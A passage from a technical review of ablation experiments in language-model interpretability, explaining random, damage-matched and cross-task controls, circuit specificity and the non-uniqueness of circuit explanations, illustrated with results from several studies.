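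A control that doesn't affect the model is a weak comparison. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions, so this control clearly affected the model. But it reduced the number of completions showing the unwanted behaviour under study only from 21 to 19, while removing the fitted direction reduced it to 9.

### Parts matched in damage

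Removing random parts, even well-matched ones, may do less general damage than removing the target, and general damage can lower any score. To address this, Cui and colleagues suggest controls matched in general damage. Suppose that removing the target raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.3 nats and lowers the task margin by 2. The experimenter draws random sets of parts of various sizes, keeps those whose removal also raises the loss by about 0.3 nats, and measures the margin. If removing these sets lowers the margin by 1.8, most of the original effect was general damage. If it lowers the margin by 0.2, general damage explains very little of the effect.

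The experimenter has to match the control lesion to the target lesion on a measure of damage other than the task score, since matching on the task score would make the two scores equal by design. Matching can also be too strict. If a network uses a concept throughout ordinary text, as it does with part of speech, losing that concept causes some of the damage measured on ordinary text, so matching on that damage hides part of the real effect. Cui and colleagues also suggest varying the size of the lesion. If the task score collapses well before general ability does, that is good evidence of a selective effect.

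*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) comes close to this kind of control. It studies how models correct themselves after an experimenter steers their activations away from the task. The researchers removed 26 autoencoder features linked to self-correction and, for comparison, three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly. Both kinds of removal had similar effects on the model's first attempts. Self-correction fell from 3.8% to 2.8% of responses without the target features and rose slightly, to 4.2%, without the random ones. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for the fall, though it was only one percentage point and most self-correction survived.

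### Unrelated tasks and fresh prompts

An effect that beats random controls may still not be specific to the task, so the experimenter repeats the removal on other tasks. Removing the five Llama-3.1-8B heads from *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* lowered scores by 40.6 points on school math problems, as mentioned earlier, and by 60.2 points on plain arithmetic, but by only 1.0 point on a measure of general ability. The effect is therefore not a general loss of ability, and the plain arithmetic result shows that the heads matter for arithmetic as a whole, not just for word problems.

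Removing the copying heads in GPT-2 small hurt copying by 0.139 nats more than it hurt arithmetic, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun that the researcher had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The heads matter for copying, but perhaps no more than for other tasks.

An unrelated task is a fair control only if a removal can lower the model's accuracy on it. If the model solves the control task with large margins, its accuracy there may stay high under the same damage that makes it fail a harder task. The effect will then look specific to the harder task when it isn't.

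If an experimenter tests many parts and keeps the strongest, some will have ranked highly by luck, and their effects will tend to shrink on new prompts. The study of copying heads therefore chose its heads on 100 prompts and measured them on another 100. The rankings of all 144 heads had a correlation of 0.974 between the two sets. This rules out luck in the choice of prompts, but not dependence on their wording, because both sets used the same template. Wording can matter a great deal. When Munigety reworded his prompts, the average effect of his name features more than halved.

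### A worked design: features for ungrammatical sentences

Hardy and Padó (2026) combined several of these controls in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* They tested whether language models contain features that respond to ungrammatical sentences and make them less probable. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs covering 13 phenomena, such as subject–verb agreement. The sentences in each pair differ in one word, and only one is grammatical. The six models ranged from GPT-2 small to a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters.

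They ranked autoencoder features by how much more active each was on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones. They then set the highest-ranked features at one layer to zero (15 of them in GPT-2) and, in a separate run, an equal number of random features. The autoencoder was also in place in the baseline run, so its reconstruction error could not cause a difference. If the features detect violations, the removal should meet three conditions at the same layer:

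- Ungrammatical sentences become more probable, and by more than after the random removal.
- The log-probability of grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05, and not significantly differently from after the random removal.
- Ungrammatical sentences gain more than grammatical ones.

In each model, 6 to 13 phenomena met the first condition. Only one, in GPT-2, met all three with statistical significance. A second table, which shows each phenomenon in GPT-2 at its best layer, has no such case. Removing the features usually made grammatical sentences more probable too. If Hardy and Padó had measured only the ungrammatical sentences, they could have reported violation detectors in every model.

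Their third condition has a flaw, however. It compares the two sentences' log-probabilities after the removal without subtracting the difference that was there before.

| Phenomenon in GPT-2 | Change, ungrammatical | Change, grammatical | Difference between the changes | Published measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | +0.263 | +0.229 | +0.034 | −0.121 |
| Filler–gap dependency | +0.594 | +0.204 | +0.391 | +0.307 |
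| Island effects | −0.796 | −0.735 | −0.062 | +0.004 |

Filler–gap dependencies and island effects both concern words that appear away from their usual place, as in questions. For subject–verb agreement, the ungrammatical sentences gained more, but the measure is negative because the model still preferred the grammatical ones. Island effects pass even though the ungrammatical sentences lost more. The difference between the changes is positive for 12 of the 13 phenomena, compared with the 8 that the table lists as passing, though some of these differences are tiny.

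The second condition can be too strict. For irregular word forms, removing the target features changed grammatical sentences by 0.016, less than the 0.029 from random features, yet the phenomenon failed the condition because the two figures differed significantly. The case against selective detectors is therefore somewhat weaker than it appears from the counts, but it is still supported by the change in grammatical sentences, which exceeded 0.05 for 10 of the 13 phenomena. Hardy and Padó also note that violation features could be spread over several layers, which removals at one layer would miss.

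### Consistency and specificity of circuits

Li and Subramani show why a circuit has to pass more than one control. They studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They measured accuracy on 200 examples per task that they had not used to find the circuits.

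The paper defines a circuit's necessity as the difference between the accuracy after removing a random set and the accuracy after removing the circuit, divided by the intact network's accuracy. The random set has the same number of parts of each type as the circuit. Specificity is the damage to a task from removing its own circuit minus the average damage from removing other tasks' circuits.

| Parts | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, means | Specificity in points, zeros | Specificity in points, means |
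|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Neurons | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |

Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and blocks reduced accuracy much more than the random control did, but ablating another task's circuit reduced it almost as much. With only the random control, a researcher would have concluded that each task has its own mechanism, when all six share one. The choice between zero and mean ablation made little difference. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and blocks and 0.86 for neurons.

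The method for scoring parts mattered far more. Overlap between two parts lists ranges from 0 (no shared parts) to 1 (identical lists). For heads and blocks, the circuits that two scoring methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while those that one method found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. With the second scoring method, average necessity was only 0.11. A claim about "the circuit" for a task should therefore include the method used to find it.

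Low consistency across prompts can also produce a misleading null result. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani removed the 256 autoencoder features that recurred across Mary-and-John prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they removed the top 10% of features for each prompt, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features encode the template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. Part of the contrast may arise because the second test removed more features, roughly 1,100 to 3,100 per prompt.

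### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even when a circuit passes every test, a different one may pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

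The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. Méloux and colleagues ran each possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, the activity of the neurons in each of these fitted 536 different assignments of logic gates. They also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied activations from one input to another and checked that the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

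As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate the number of truly competing explanations. Adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, and the circuit test checks only whether the final answer is right, so it has the same weakness as accuracy, described above. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed interventions on the intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one. They suggest requiring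 an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, and testing it against several criteria.

Knock-outs can help with the first of these, as in the completeness test described earlier, but they can't distinguish the OR network from the preemption network, because both give identical removal results. Méloux and colleagues add that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. They studied tiny networks, and it is still unknown how far the problem extends to language models.

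### Reading the pattern of results

Most results fit one of five patterns, and each leaves several explanations open.

| Pattern | Readings still open | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from single or joint removals | The task doesn't use the parts; another copy or backup remains; the score can't register the effect; the replacement still carries the information | Measure margins, change the replacement value, then remove parts already known to matter and repeat |
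| No effect from single removals, but an effect from joint removal | Either part is enough and both are active; one is a standby; the parts add up and accuracy hides it; the joint removal creates off-distribution activity | Compute the interaction in margins, record each part's activity in the intact network, and run the distance checks |
| An effect in one context only | The encodings are separate; they partly overlap; the other context doesn't use the concept at that layer | Fit an eraser in the other context and complete the transfer table |
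| Damage everywhere | Every task needs the part; the part combines unrelated functions; the removal disrupts the network in general | Use controls matched in damage, remove smaller parts, and try a milder replacement |
| Improvement after removal | The part usually opposes right answers; it hurts on these prompts and helps on others; the removal favours an answer that is common in the test set | Test prompts on which the part should help, and remove it together with other parts |

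Improvements are easy to misread because the experimenter often selects prompts that the model gets wrong. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested 25 prompts on which Minerva-7B seemed to encode the right answer but gave a false one. Removing the direction for the false answer's token corrected 11 answers and made 3 worse, while removing a random direction did neither. The control shows that the direction matters, but not that the model would be more accurate overall without it, since the same token is the right answer to other questions.

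Removing two groups of heads together can overturn a conclusion drawn from removing each group separately. In Pythia 1B, Xu removed five heads that attend to the right name, and accuracy on the Mary-and-John task rose by 7 points. Removing random heads from the same layers raised it by 2.7 points on average, so Xu classified the chosen heads as correlates, which accompany the behaviour without causing it. Removing five heads that attend to the repeated name lowered accuracy by 33 points. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 points and changed the margin from +4.00 to −0.47, so the model now scored the wrong name higher. The interaction is 53 − (−7) − 33 = +27 points, which suggests that the supposed correlates do contribute to the behaviour when the other group is removed. Some of this interaction may arise because accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero, so confirming it would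 require the margin after each separate removal.
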